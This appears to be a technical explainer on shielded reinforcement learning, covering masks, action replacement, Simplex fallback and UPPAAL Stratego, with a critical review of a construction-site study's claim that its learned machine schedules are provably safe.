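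For a site with a single charger, the procedure would at least show that ten machines are too many. Each machine must return to the charger within five steps of its last visit, and the charger holds one machine per step, so it can serve at most five machines in rotation. With six or more, the safe set is empty, so no controller, learned or programmed, can keep the rule forever. The operator needs a second charger or fewer machines. This is useful to know before training starts, though here simple arithmetic gives the same answer much faster.

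Leaving out variables that have no effect on the rule can slow the growth. Goodall and colleagues give the example of a version of Pac-Man in which the player collects coins and must avoid a ghost. Every coin doubles the number of states, since it is either still there or gone, but no coin affects where the ghost can go, so a model without coins gives the same safe set. On the site, the battery model could likewise leave out the amount of gravel in the hopper. But it has to include the distances and batteries of all machines that share a charger, so leaving out variables doesn't solve the problem for large fleets, although splitting the shield into smaller ones can.

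### The origin of shielded reinforcement learning

In 2015, Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and co-authors proposed attaching a shield to a finished system to enforce safety properties while it runs. Both also co-wrote the 2017 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues that placed the shield between a learner and its environment, which is usually cited as the origin of shielded reinforcement learning. Earlier work had also computed a set of safe actions and then learned within it, and Alshiekh and colleagues mention two similar methods, one from 2015 and one from 2016.

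The 2017 paper added a separation between the shield and the learner. The computation needed to build the shield depends on the rule and on an abstract model of the environment, while the learner may work with far more detail. In the paper's driving experiment, a neural network received the car's position and heading in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. The shield's only input was which walls were less than 60 pixels away. In an experiment with the video game *Seaquest*, the network received the raw screen images, while the shield used the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. With the shield, the submarine never broke its two rules about surfacing, and its score was about the same as without one.

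In these small problems, computing a shield on a desktop computer took 2 seconds for the car, 2 seconds for a 9 × 9 grid with bombs, 0.6 seconds for a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, and less than a second for the water tank. The water tank's game has 602 positions, one of which stands for all violations and another for all cases in which the tank behaves in a way the model excludes.

The tank's shield allows for the worst case at low levels too. It keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could flow out before a closed valve is allowed to reopen. Closing it at 3 litres might be safe, but this is not guaranteed.

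For the guarantee to hold, the abstract model must include everything the real system can do. It may include things the real system cannot do, but this makes the shield stricter. In the charger example, suppose the model uses the readings of a battery gauge that shows only "empty", "low" (1 or 2 units) or "high" (3 or 4 units). At distance 2, "low" is now a dead end, because it could mean 1 unit. A machine at distance 1 with a "high" reading might have 3 units, and would then arrive at distance 2 with a "low" reading. So the shield never lets the machine go to distance 2, although the finer model shows that it could work there safely.

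Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, in that it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. The real site may not be that environment, so a shield is "most permissive" only relative to a model.

### Solving the game first, then learning

The tool UPPAAL Stratego carries out both steps. *Uppaal Stratego* (David, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for stochastic priced timed games. These are networks of timed automata in which the controller chooses some transitions and the environment chooses the others. The model also specifies how likely each of the environment's choices is, and has price variables that add up quantities such as waiting time or energy.

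The tool first drops the prices and probabilities, which affect how likely events are and what they cost but not which events can happen in the model. This leaves a timed game, for which a solver called UPPAAL Tiga computes the most permissive safe strategy. The tool then restores the prices and probabilities and runs simulations to learn a low-cost strategy that uses only the actions the safe strategy permits. The learned strategy may not achieve the lowest possible cost, but it keeps the safe strategy's guarantee. The tool can also estimate the learned strategy's average cost or the probability of some event by simulating it many times.

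The paper's example has four people who share a newspaper. Only one of them can read a given section at a time, each wants the sections in a different order, and the reading times vary. The tool first computed a strategy that guarantees that one reader, Kim, finishes in time to reach his plane within an hour. A check showed that this strategy could not guarantee the same for Marius. The tool then learned, within Kim's strategy, how to help Peter finish in time too. From simulated runs, it estimated that Jakob would finish with a probability of at least 0.9 under the resulting strategy. Kim's guarantee, by contrast, comes from the exact solver and covers every possible reading time in the model.

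The method can handle Kim's deadline, since David and colleagues note that timed games have a most permissive strategy for goals with a deadline as well as for safety rules.

### Which models the exact solver can handle

According to UPPAAL's documentation, exact synthesis works on timed game automata. Their clocks all run at the same rate, and their other variables take finitely many values. The solver can treat time as continuous because it works with zones, which are sets of clock values defined by limits on the clocks and on the differences between them. One zone can cover infinitely many moments, such as every time at which a transporter has been full for at most one time unit. The transporter's deadline rule can therefore be represented without rounding.

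The exact solver cannot handle floating-point numbers or clocks that run at arbitrary rates, which UPPAAL supports in queries it answers by simulation. Price variables are a partial exception, since they can grow at different rates in different locations. The solver can ignore them because, according to UPPAAL's introduction to Stratego, a model may not place conditions on their values.

This affects rules about batteries, because a machine's charge falls at different rates if it uses more power when driving than when loading. A price variable can add up the energy so that the learner uses less of it, but it cannot express the rule that the battery must never run flat, because that would require a condition on the variable's value. For the exact solver, the designers have to count the battery in whole units, as in the charger example, and round every use of energy up. The guarantee then also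 holds for the real battery, but the machines leave some of its charge unused.

For models that do not fit, such as a vehicle with continuous speed and position, *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) presents a tool that computes an approximate solution. The tool divides the range of each variable into intervals, which splits the state space into cells, and solves the same kind of game on the cells. To find out where an action can lead, it simulates the action from several sample points in each cell. If the samples miss a dangerous outcome, the shield may permit an action that it should block. Users can test the finished shield with further simulations, but these provide statistical evidence, not a proof.

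## How are the rules applied during training and in operation?

A rule can be applied before the machine chooses an action, after it chooses one, after it breaks the rule, or after training ends. The timing determines whether the rule holds during training, and it affects what the machine learns and whether the shield can later be switched off.

### One decision, step by step

Take the single machine from the charger example, one step from the charger with its battery at 61%. One decision goes like this:

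1. The controller reads the sensors and translates the readings into a state of the model. A full battery has four units, so 61% is 2.44 units, which the controller rounds down to 2.
2. Each monitor updates its own state from the facts that are now true. The battery rule needs no memory. A rule such as "no more than two steps in a row on a bomb" would advance its count here.
3. The shield looks up the mask, the list of permitted actions for this state. It contains "work" and "move closer". "Move away" is missing because it leads to the dead end at distance 2 with 1 unit.
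4. The policy chooses from the mask, say "work".
5. The machine works, and the site moves to a new state.
6. During training, the learner records the old state, the action, the reward, the new state and the new state's mask, and updates its estimates.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that connects shields to standard learning programs. The library does the computationally intensive work once, before training, but the user must do the translation in step 1. The shield fails if the translation is wrong. For example, if the controller rounded 2.44 up to 3, the mask would permit "move away", and the machine would arrive at distance 2 with 1.44 units when it needs 2 to get back.

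With two machines and a central shield, the mask lists joint actions.

### Four ways to join a learner and a rule

| Method | Does the rule hold in training? | Does it hold in operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Masking: remove forbidden actions before the choice | yes | yes, while the mask stays on |
| Replacement: swap a forbidden choice for a permitted action | yes | yes, while the shield stays on |
| Early termination: end the run with a penalty after a violation | no | no |
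| Checking afterwards: examine the finished policy by model checking | no | yes, if the policy passes and then stays fixed |

Every "yes" assumes that the model covers everything the real site can do.

### What a mask does to the updates

In Q-learning, the mask has to appear in the update as well as in the choice of action. The new estimate becomes

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over a′ in permitted(s′) only

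Suppose every entry in the table starts at 5, since high starting values encourage a learner to try things. The machine works at distance 1 with 2 units, earns 1 point and has 1 unit left. Only "move closer" is permitted there, and its entry has settled at 2. With γ = 0.9, the masked estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. An ordinary maximum would use the initial 5 for "work" and give 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. That 5 would never be corrected, because the mask never lets the machine try "work" in that state. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) restricts the maximum to permitted actions so that optimistic values don't spread through actions the machine cannot take.

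A policy network has no maximum to restrict. It computes a score z for each action and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b)

The mask sets the score of each forbidden action to minus infinity, or in practice to a very large negative number, before the scores are converted to probabilities. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) gives an example with three actions that have equal scores. Each has a probability of 1/3, and masking the third action changes the probabilities to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The probabilities of the permitted actions stay in the same proportion to one another.

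The mask also changes how the network learns. After the machine takes action a, a basic policy-gradient update moves the score of each action i in proportion to

(advantage of a) × (1 if i = a, otherwise 0, minus π(i | s))

where the advantage measures how much better the action turned out than expected. A masked action has probability 0 and is never the one taken, so its score does not move. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) contains a proof that these masked updates are still valid policy gradients.

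Some programs apply the mask when choosing an action but ignore it when updating the policy. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a paper on learning to play a strategy game, calls this naive masking, because the policy that chooses the actions then differs from the policy used to compute the update.

Training without any mask can also make a learner avoid valid actions. When a loader gets a penalty for trying to unload anywhere except at the hopper, training lowers the score for unloading. Because one network computes the scores for all states, the score can also fall at the hopper before the loader has ever been there. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) finds that this effect can suppress valid actions exponentially in states the learner has not yet visited.

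### Replacing an action, and which one to credit

Masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts a mask. Under replacement, the policy can choose any action, and the shield substitutes another only if that action is forbidden. Replacement therefore works with any learning algorithm, and with a policy already trained independently of the shield.

When a shield blocks an action, it needs a substitute. Pranger and Könighofer list a fixed action such as braking, the permitted action with the lowest risk, and the one with the highest Q-value, which disturbs the policy least. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest Q-value. Alshiekh and colleagues let the learner rank several actions, and their shield executes the first safe one. Under a central shield, replacing one machine's action may be enough. For example, if both machines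 are at distance 2 with 3 units and are both about to work, the shield has to send only one of them back.

Suppose the machine is at distance 2 with 2 units and proposes "work", but the shield makes it move closer instead. The reward that follows results from moving closer, so the learner should credit it to that action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same advice for the part of a learner that estimates values.

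Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to update the entry for "work" when the shield replaces that action with a substitute. The learner can give "work" a penalty, and so learn that the action is forbidden without ever carrying it out. Or it can give "work" the same reward as the substitute. The two actions then end up with the same value, which is accurate as long as the shield keeps replacing one with the other.

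The evidence on penalties is mixed. In the comparison reported in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), adding a penalty whenever the shield changed an action worked best. But in one of the grid experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, every version with penalties settled on a suboptimal path. The 2022 comparison also showed that recording the executed action made training with action replacement worse, possibly because the policy itself would rarely have chosen the substitute. The paper recommends recording executed actions only for off-policy methods, such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that the policy being trained did not choose.

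### When convergence results survive

Alshiekh and colleagues treat the shield and the environment as a single Markov decision process. Under masking, this process excludes the forbidden actions. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes therefore also converges on this one, and the best policy it can find is the best one that obeys the rule.

The argument holds only if the learner sees the state of the monitors as well as the state of the site. Otherwise, the robot on the bomb would sometimes be allowed to stay and sometimes not, with nothing in its observations to explain the difference. For rules without memory, the state of the site is usually enough. If the shield replaces actions, the way it picks substitutes must also stay the same over time, though it can pick randomly if the probabilities are fixed.

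Picking the substitute with the highest Q-value breaks the second condition, because Q-values change during training. This doesn't harm Q-learning if the learner credits only executed actions and uses the masked maximum. Its convergence doesn't depend on how actions are selected, as long as every permitted action keeps being tried.

None of this helps with several separate learners. Each still faces an environment that changes as the others learn, with or without a shield.

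### Why the shield has to stay on

A policy that has never broken a rule while shielded may break it soon after the shield is removed. In the Q-learning example, the forbidden action "work" still has its starting value of 5 and the permitted action "move closer" has a value of 2, so without the mask the machine works until its battery is empty.

A policy network has a milder form of the problem. Suppose that at distance 1 with 2 units, the scores for "work", "move closer" and "move away" all start at 1, and "move away" is masked. Training raises the score for "work" to 3 and lowers the score for "move closer" to −1, so with the mask on, the machine works 98% of the time. The score for "move away" is still 1, so without the mask, the machine has about a 12% chance of choosing that action, which strands it. This example treats the state in isolation. In a real network, training on other states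 would also shift the masked score, in either direction. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points to the same imbalance, in which training lowers the scores of permitted actions that turn out badly but leaves those of forbidden actions unchanged.

Replacing forbidden actions and penalizing the learner for proposing them teaches it to avoid them, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still choose them. They conclude that the shield must stay active after training under both ways of crediting the proposed action.

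### Ending the run, or checking the policy afterwards

Early termination ends a run when the machine breaks the rule. The learner receives a penalty and loses any reward it could still have earned. The method is common in simulators because it is simple. Like any other penalty, it discourages violations but does not prevent them, so the rule is not guaranteed to hold in training or in operation. It also cuts short many runs early in training, so the learner rarely sees the later parts of the task.

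Penalties can make a violation attractive. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's test environments, an agent loses 0.01 points per step and 1 point when an opponent catches it, which ends the run. An agent that can't yet find the goal loses less by getting caught at once than by wandering for 200 steps.

Checking afterwards leaves training alone and examines the result. Once the policy is fixed, nothing in the model is left to choose, and the site becomes a Markov chain with

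P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

Goodall and colleagues reduce breaking a rule to reaching a bad monitor state. To check a hard rule, a program therefore only has to follow this chain and the monitor from the starting state through every possible outcome and look for such a state. For example, suppose a machine works at distance 1 until it has 1 unit left and then returns. It passes through five states, including the charger, and ends where it started. The rule holds, and the program never has to check the other ten states.

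A failed check produces a run that breaks the rule, but it does not repair the policy. The check has to cover the version of the policy that the machine will use. A network that uses the formula above gives every unmasked action some probability, so it will usually fail a check against a hard rule unless the machine always takes the most probable action. Any further learning invalidates the result. Pranger and Könighofer name COOL-MC and MoGym as tools for this kind of check.

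### Does a shield speed up learning?

Shielding often sped up learning in the experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, whose paper shows the results mostly as learning curves. In the water tank problem, all learners found an optimal policy, but those with a shield needed much less time. On the 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, only the learner that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties found the best path. Part of that gain comes from the fact that a learner with three ranked actions can update up to four entries in one step when the shield rejects a choice.

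Pranger and Könighofer compared a standard policy-gradient algorithm with its masked version in two small grid worlds, averaging five training runs per setting. In one, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a slip probability of 0.1. It gains 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. The shield blocked any action whose risk of ending in the lava was above 1% in one setting and 0.1% in another. Both shielded versions reached high rewards early. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the other world, where an opponent patrols the grid, the shield blocked any action that carried a risk. The shielded agent soon reached the goal reliably, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent.

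The shielded agents on the slippery tiles still had a few accidents because the limit applies to each action separately. A hundred actions with a 1% risk each can add up to a 63% risk over the run. The comparison is also uneven because the shield came from a complete model of the grid, so the shielded agents started with knowledge that the others had to discover. Operators who already have such a model lose nothing by using it, but the results don't show that shielding would justify the effort of building one.

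### Monitors on a running learner

A designer can also leave out the game and attach monitors directly to a learner, as Mallozzi does with a system called WiseML. Each monitor checks one invariant and is active only in a certain context, for example near water. When the learner proposes an action that would break the invariant in the next step, the monitor deducts points. Designers can also set the monitor to block the action. The system then executes an action the designers chose for this case or, if there is none, has the learner propose another.

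Each test grid had two rooms, a door, a light switch and water on a quarter of the free tiles. Stepping into the water killed the agent and ended the run. On each grid, agents trained with and without the monitors until they converged or reached a limit of 10,000 steps per tile.

| Grid | Converged with monitors | Converged without | Average deaths without monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 96% | 78% | 4,484 |
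| 9 × 9 | 91% | 48% | 8,302 |
| 11 × 11 | 81% | 33% | 5,970 |
| 13 × 13 | 55% | 9% | 2,664 |
| 15 × 15 | 66% | 2% | 3,053 |

The death counts cover training runs that converged. With monitors there were no deaths, and learning was 39% to 55% faster on average. The figure for the largest grid rests on very few runs, since the unmonitored learner almost never converged there. (The thesis also gives the number of test grids inconsistently, as 150 in one place and ten per size in another.)

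The safety result is clear, at least with the perfect sensors the experiment assumed, but the speed result is harder to interpret because some monitors did part of the task. They switched on the light and opened the door whenever the agent stood in front of them, and the agent needed both to reach the goal.

Looking one step ahead is enough to avoid water that stays where it is, since the agent can always turn away, but it would not be enough to keep the battery from running out. If a machine at distance 1 with 2 units of battery moves away, it breaks no rule in the next step, but it is then at distance 2 with 1 unit and will run flat one step later, whatever it does. Mallozzi argues that the monitors should stay on after training, although the experiments covered only training.

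### When no action is permitted

In proving their shield correct, Alshiekh and colleagues show that the mask is never empty if the machine starts in the safe set and the site behaves as the model describes. An empty mask in operation therefore means that something the proof does not cover has happened. A sensor may have given a wrong reading, or a wheel may have slipped when the model does not include slipping.

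Not every shield reports when the environment has done something its model excludes. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, every action then counts as safe, so the mask allows them all just when guidance would be most useful. Designers who use this construction should treat that state as an alarm and have it trigger a fallback.

When the mask is empty, Pranger and Könighofer's library permits the actions with the lowest risk. This requires probabilities, because the worst-case game does not distinguish likely failures from unlikely ones. In the charger model where one move in a million slips, the hard rule permits no action at distance 1 with 1 unit. Yet moving closer in that state fails only once in a million times, whereas working always fails.

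### Handing over to a verified controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, has an efficient but unverified controller, a simple fallback controller with a proof of safety, and a switch between them. The efficient controller runs the machine by default. Before each action, the switch checks whether every possible outcome is a state from which the simple controller can keep the rule. If any outcome isn't, the simple controller takes over. The proof has to cover only the simple controller and the switch, so a learned policy can replace the efficient controller.

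A shield accounts for every way of keeping the rule, while Simplex relies on one, so Simplex may have to intervene earlier. For a single machine, the simple controller could be "drive straight back to the charger". This works from all 12 states of the safe set, so Simplex doesn't have to intervene any earlier than a shield would. For two machines that share the charger, the same controller fails whenever both are the same distance away, even with full batteries, because they arrive together. A better controller would give one of them priority.

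Some designs replace the verified parts with learned ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes recovery policies, which learn to steer a machine out of risky regions. Goodall and colleagues describe a check that uses a statistical model learned from data to predict whether a backup policy could still return the machine to safety. Both methods help where nobody has an exact model, but neither guarantees safety in every possible run.

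### Why stopping can be unsafe

Stopping is often the natural fallback for a machine working alone. It is safe if the machine can halt in time and nothing bad can happen while it is stopped, but other machines can make the second condition false.

Suppose machine A is at the charger and machine B is one step away with 1 unit of charge left. This state is in the safe set because A can leave as B arrives. Now A detects a fault and stops where it is. A is safe, but it has broken the guarantee B depended on, so B must either enter an occupied charger or run out of charge outside it.

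The designers therefore have to model stopping as something A may do at any time. B has to return with one more unit in reserve for each extra step that A may block the charger. If A may stay there for good, no reserve is large enough, and B needs another charger or someone who can move A out of the way.

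## What did the construction-site study show?

The contracts for a loader and a transporter in the sections above come from a study at Mälardalen University in Sweden. Ali and colleagues simulated a site where three machines have to move 2,000 tons of material, wrote six safety contracts for them and used Q-learning to find an efficient way to do the job. The machines broke the battery rule in about a quarter of the simulated missions when they acted at random, but broke none of the contracts when they followed the learned strategy. This is good evidence that the strategy makes the simulated site safer, but it does not prove that the strategy never breaks a rule.

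The study appeared at DECSoS, a workshop on dependable cyber-physical systems held in Stockholm on 9 September 2025 alongside the SAFECOMP conference. The paper is in *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops. Proceedings* (2026). Mälardalen University's *When Machines Work Together*, an April 2026 article for a general audience, calls the learned policies "provably safe".

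### The machines and the orchestrator

A digger excavates material and piles it up, a loader moves it from the pile into a transporter, and the transporter takes it to a dump. The study models each machine as a timed automaton whose locations stand for activities such as travelling, digging, waiting and charging. The battery level falls at one rate while a machine travels and at another while it works. The pile grows at a fixed rate while the digger adds to it.

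The loader waits at the site until the pile holds at least two scoops and a transporter has set a flag marking itself as available. The loader then fills the transporter, which drives to the dump, unloads within a fixed time limit and returns for more if its battery will last another round.

A fourth automaton, the Executor, represents the orchestrator, the central controller that assigns tasks to machines and tracks their progress. It activates the three machines, keeps comparing the amount delivered with the 2,000-ton target, and signals them to stop once they reach it. If a monitor detects a breach of contract, the Executor declares the mission a failure and starts a shutdown. The paper's general description also mentions less drastic responses, such as reassigning tasks or waiting until it is safe to work again, but in the Executor model a breach ends the mission.

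### The choices left to Q-learning

The site has one charging station, which takes one machine at a time. A machine is supposed to go there when its battery falls below 20%, and has to wait if the station is occupied. The model leaves open when and how to charge. The digger, for example, can go early to avoid a queue or keep working on a low battery. At the station, a machine can charge to 100% or swap batteries, which is faster but requires a fully charged spare. The loader and the transporter face similar choices.

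These decisions affect the other machines. The loader can keep working while the digger charges if the pile is large, but it soon has nothing to load if the digger waits until the pile is nearly gone. A machine that takes the spare battery saves time, but the next machine may then have to charge the slow way. Learning is a reasonable tool here because the best moment to charge depends jointly on the pile, the three batteries and the transporter's position.

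The learner trains on simulated missions, using a cost that the designers define. Ali and colleagues call the resulting strategy Safe2.

### The six contracts

Each contract has its own monitor, which sets a shared breach flag when it enters its bad state.

| Contract | Requirement | What the monitor treats as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | A machine below 20% stops working and goes to a safe state | A machine works with less than 20% |
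| Charging queue | At most one machine waits for an occupied charger | Two machines wait while the charger is occupied |
| Start of loading | The loader works only when a transporter is available | The loader works without one |
| End of loading | A full transporter stops loading and leaves within one time unit | It is still loading after one time unit |
| Pile | The digger and the loader never use the pile at the same time | Both use it at once |
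| Termination | After success or a breach, every machine returns home | The shutdown signal does not come in time |

Some of the monitors check less than the written contract requires. The termination contract is about where the machines end up, but its monitor only checks that the Executor gives the signal within a time limit. A transporter that received the signal and then ran out of power on the way home would pass. The battery contract's monitor doesn't check whether machines go to the home site, as the contract requires, or to the charging station, where the automata send them.

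The queue contract is also weaker than it may look. The site has only three machines, so if one is charging, the others breach the contract only if both are waiting at the station. The contract allows one machine to wait while another charges, even though this leaves only one at work.

### The results

Ali and colleagues counted violations by statistical model checking, which estimates the probability of an event by simulating a model many times and counting how often the event occurs. According to UPPAAL's documentation, every automaton draws a random delay in each step of a simulated run, and the one with the shortest delay acts first. *Statistical Model Checking for Priced Timed Automata* (2012) explains that simulation, unlike an exhaustive search, cannot give 100% confidence in the result, although the probability of an error can be bounded.

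For each contract, the tool estimated how often its monitor would enter the bad state within 3,000 time units. The paper does not relate a time unit to minutes or hours.

| Contract | Without the learned strategy | With the learned strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 78 of 327 runs (95% interval: 19.3% to 28.9%) | 0 of 72 runs |
| Pile | 95% interval: 22.3% to 29.9% | 0 of 72 runs |
| The other four | not reported | 0 of 72 runs each |

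With the strategy, the machines reached the target after about 600 time units.

The figure for the pile is less reliable than the one for the battery. The paper doesn't give the number of runs behind it, and both ends of its interval have the same last four digits as the battery interval (0.193363 and 0.223363 at the lower end, 0.288507 and 0.298507 at the upper). Two separate estimates would rarely match this way, so at least one of the intervals may contain a copying error.

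The battery result alone is strong enough to show that the strategy helps. Even if the true violation rate without the strategy were 19.3%, the bottom of its interval, the chance of 72 runs in a row without a violation would be about one in five million. The top of the tool's interval for 0 violations in 72 runs is 5.0%, so even at the least favorable ends of both intervals, the strategy cuts violations to roughly a quarter.

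### How much do 72 clean runs prove?

The number 72 appears to come from UPPAAL's default settings. Unless the user chooses a number of runs, the tool runs simulations until it can estimate the probability to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. According to UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals*, this takes 411 runs when the probability is close to 50%, but the tool can stop after 72 when the probability is close to zero. At these settings, according to the same page, the tool cannot distinguish between probabilities of 5% or less. The battery figures also fit these settings, since 78 of 327 is 23.9% and the upper end of the interval is just under 5 points higher.

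Suppose each mission breaks a rule with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n simulated missions are all clean is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this chance is below 5% for some value of p, the clean runs rule out that value at 95% confidence. The highest value that 72 clean runs leave open is

1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 0.041

or 4.1%. This is a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of error into the upper end. UPPAAL computes a two-sided interval, with half of the risk at each end, and so its upper limit is

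1 − 0.025^(1/72) ≈ 0.050

The "rule of three" approximates the one-sided limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean runs, which gives 4.2% here.

| True violation rate | Chance of 72 clean runs | Clean runs needed to rule this rate out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% | 29 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 59 |
| 1% | 48% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 93% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.3% | 29,956 |

A strategy that breaks the battery rule in one mission out of a hundred would therefore pass this test almost half the time. On a site that completes one mission a day, it would cause three or four violations a year.

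Testing six contracts instead of one does not raise the upper limit on the overall violation rate much. If the tool simulated separate runs for each contract, it produced 432 runs in total, all without a violation. The chance of seeing no violations is below 5% if the six violation rates add up to more than 4.2%. At 95% confidence, the chance that a mission breaks any of the six rules is therefore also at most about 4.2%.

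About 3,000 runs per contract without a violation would bring the limit below 0.1%, though no number of runs would bring it to zero. If one violation occurred, getting below 0.1% would take about 4,700 runs in total, with no second violation. The tool can also test whether a probability is below a chosen value, and UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries* notes that this needs fewer simulations than estimating the probability from both sides. Either test would be a large improvement on 72 runs, and neither would require changing the model or the strategy.

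For this result, Ali and colleagues claim only high statistical confidence that the probability of a violation is low. The simulations don't support the word "provably" in the university's article. Any proof would have to come from the way the model or the learning is set up.

### What the guards leave open

The paper offers one possible basis for such a proof. It states that guards, the conditions on transitions, block any step that would violate a contract. If guards blocked every unsafe step, no strategy could break a rule, however badly it was learned.

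The simulations without the learned strategy test this claim. When a query names no strategy, the tool chooses among the available transitions at random. In UPPAAL's cruise-control example, a car that accelerates and brakes at random gets too close to the car in front within 100 seconds in about 85% of runs. A random controller on the construction site can take only steps that the guards allow, yet it broke the battery rule in 78 of 327 runs. Unless Ali and colleagues removed guards for these simulations, which the paper does not mention, the model contains unsafe steps that no guard blocks.

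The description of the machines suggests where these steps occur. The digger can choose to keep working on a low battery, which the battery contract forbids. Before the loader starts at the pile, it checks how much material there is and whether a transporter is present, but neither check depends on whether the digger is using the pile.

According to the paper, the learned strategy avoided these steps because a simulated mission that runs into a violation incurs a penalty or ends early. Neither the penalty nor the early ending rules out violations, and the paper does not report the size of the penalty or the number of training runs.

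Guards seem to enforce some of the other contracts. The loader cannot start without an available transporter, and the transporter stays until it is full. A random controller might therefore satisfy the contract on the start of loading as reliably as the learned strategy does. Without a violation rate for random control, the 72 clean runs for this contract do not show that learning contributed anything.

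The termination contract covers shutdown after a successful mission and shutdown after a breach. If the learned strategy rarely or never causes a breach, as the other results suggest, the 72 runs tested almost only the first case. Shutdown after a breach would need a separate test in which someone triggers a breach on purpose.

### Why the learning query is not a proof

The strategy comes from a query of this form:

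strategy s = minE(cost) [≤ T] {discrete variables} → {continuous variables} : <> goal

Given this query, the tool searches for a strategy with the lowest expected cost, in runs that end after T time units or when the machines reach the goal. The two lists specify which variables the learner may use for its decisions. The contracts are not part of the query, so they can influence the result only through the model, by changing a mission's cost or when it ends.

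Minimising an expected cost allows a small risk if the saving is large enough. In an example from UPPAAL, a traveller can go by bike, car or train and should arrive within an hour. The car is quick in ten cases out of eleven, but can take up to 140 minutes in heavy traffic. With a strategy that the tool learned by minimising travel time, the traveller mostly takes the car, needs 15.4 minutes on average and arrives within the hour with a probability of about 0.94. The exact solver finds a strategy that always gets the traveller there in time, but the average is about 33 minutes. When the tool learns within that safe strategy, the average falls to 22.4 minutes and arrival within the hour is still guaranteed.

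The published query for the construction site has the same form as the query for the first strategy in this example, which is sometimes late. To produce the third strategy, the query would have to end with "under" and the name of a safe strategy that the exact solver had already computed. Larsen (2019) describes the process for using UPPAAL Stratego in this order, with the safe strategy computed first and then used in the later query. Ali and colleagues do not report an exact synthesis step.

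The learned strategy may not be optimal either, since UPPAAL's learner is not guaranteed to converge to an optimal strategy if it observes only some of the variables, according to the tool's documentation. The choice of observed variables also matters for safety. For example, if a designer left out the loader's position, the learner could not tell an occupied pile from a free one when all the other observed variables were the same.

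### What the comparison leaves out

The study compares a random controller with a learned strategy, both with the six contracts in place. The difference between 24% and 0% therefore shows the effect of learning in a model with contracts, but not how much the contracts contributed.

To find out, the researchers could train a second learner on the same site with the same cost for time and energy, but no penalty or early end for violations. If this learner also followed the rules, the contracts would have added little on this site, perhaps because machines that avoid queues and flat batteries also finish sooner. If it often broke the rules, the contracts would be the reason for the clean runs. The study also lacks a comparison with a simple hand-written controller, such as one that sends machines to charge at 25% and makes the digger and the loader take turns at the pile. Such a controller might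 also have had 72 clean runs, and it would be easier to check.

The paper does not report how long the random controller takes, or how quickly a learner could finish if it did not have to follow the rules, so readers cannot tell whether a completion time of 600 time units is fast or how much time the contracts add. It also does not estimate how often the strategy reaches the target, and a strategy with no violations could still leave some missions unfinished.

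An earlier study of a very similar site, *Formal Modeling and Strategy Synthesis for Resource Optimization in System of Systems* (2025) by Ali, Naeem and colleagues, seems to provide the missing comparison. It used the same tool and the same three types of machine, but no safety contracts. The learned strategy cut the time for moving 1,000 tons by 37%, from 1,455 to 915 time units. The published query for this result specifies a single simulated run.

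These numbers cannot serve as the baseline for the later study. Machines at the later site moved twice as much material in two thirds of the time, about three times the rate. Safety contracts would not make machines three times as fast, so the two models must differ in other ways, such as speeds or load sizes. The earlier paper also includes no violation rates, so it does not show whether a learner without contracts would have broken the rules.

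### How to get a guarantee about the model

The simplest improvement would be to add the missing guards. For the pile, one shared variable is enough. A machine may start using the pile only if the variable is "free". It sets the variable to "taken" when it starts and back to "free" when it leaves. "At most one machine is using the pile" is then an invariant, because it is true at the start and every transition preserves it. In the newspaper example of David and colleagues, four such variables ensure that only one person reads each section at a time. With this guard, even a random controller would never break the rule, and the 72 simulations for the pile would be unnecessary.

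The battery rule is harder to enforce. The designers could add a guard that forces a machine to stop working at 20% battery, but a guard applies only to the current step. If the loader has to leave when the transporter is half full, the transporter may wait in the loading bay while its battery runs down. If the guards for two contracts together leave a machine no permitted step, the model gets stuck. Avoiding these situations requires looking beyond the current step.

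The exact solver does this. The designers would ask for a strategy under which the breach flag is never set, using the query

strategy safe = control: A[] !Contract_Breached

and then run the learning query "under safe". According to UPPAAL's documentation, the solver either returns such a strategy or reports that none exists, which would mean that the six contracts cannot all hold on this site as modelled. The designers would first have to count the battery in whole units, as in the charger example, and express the amounts of material in a form the solver accepts.

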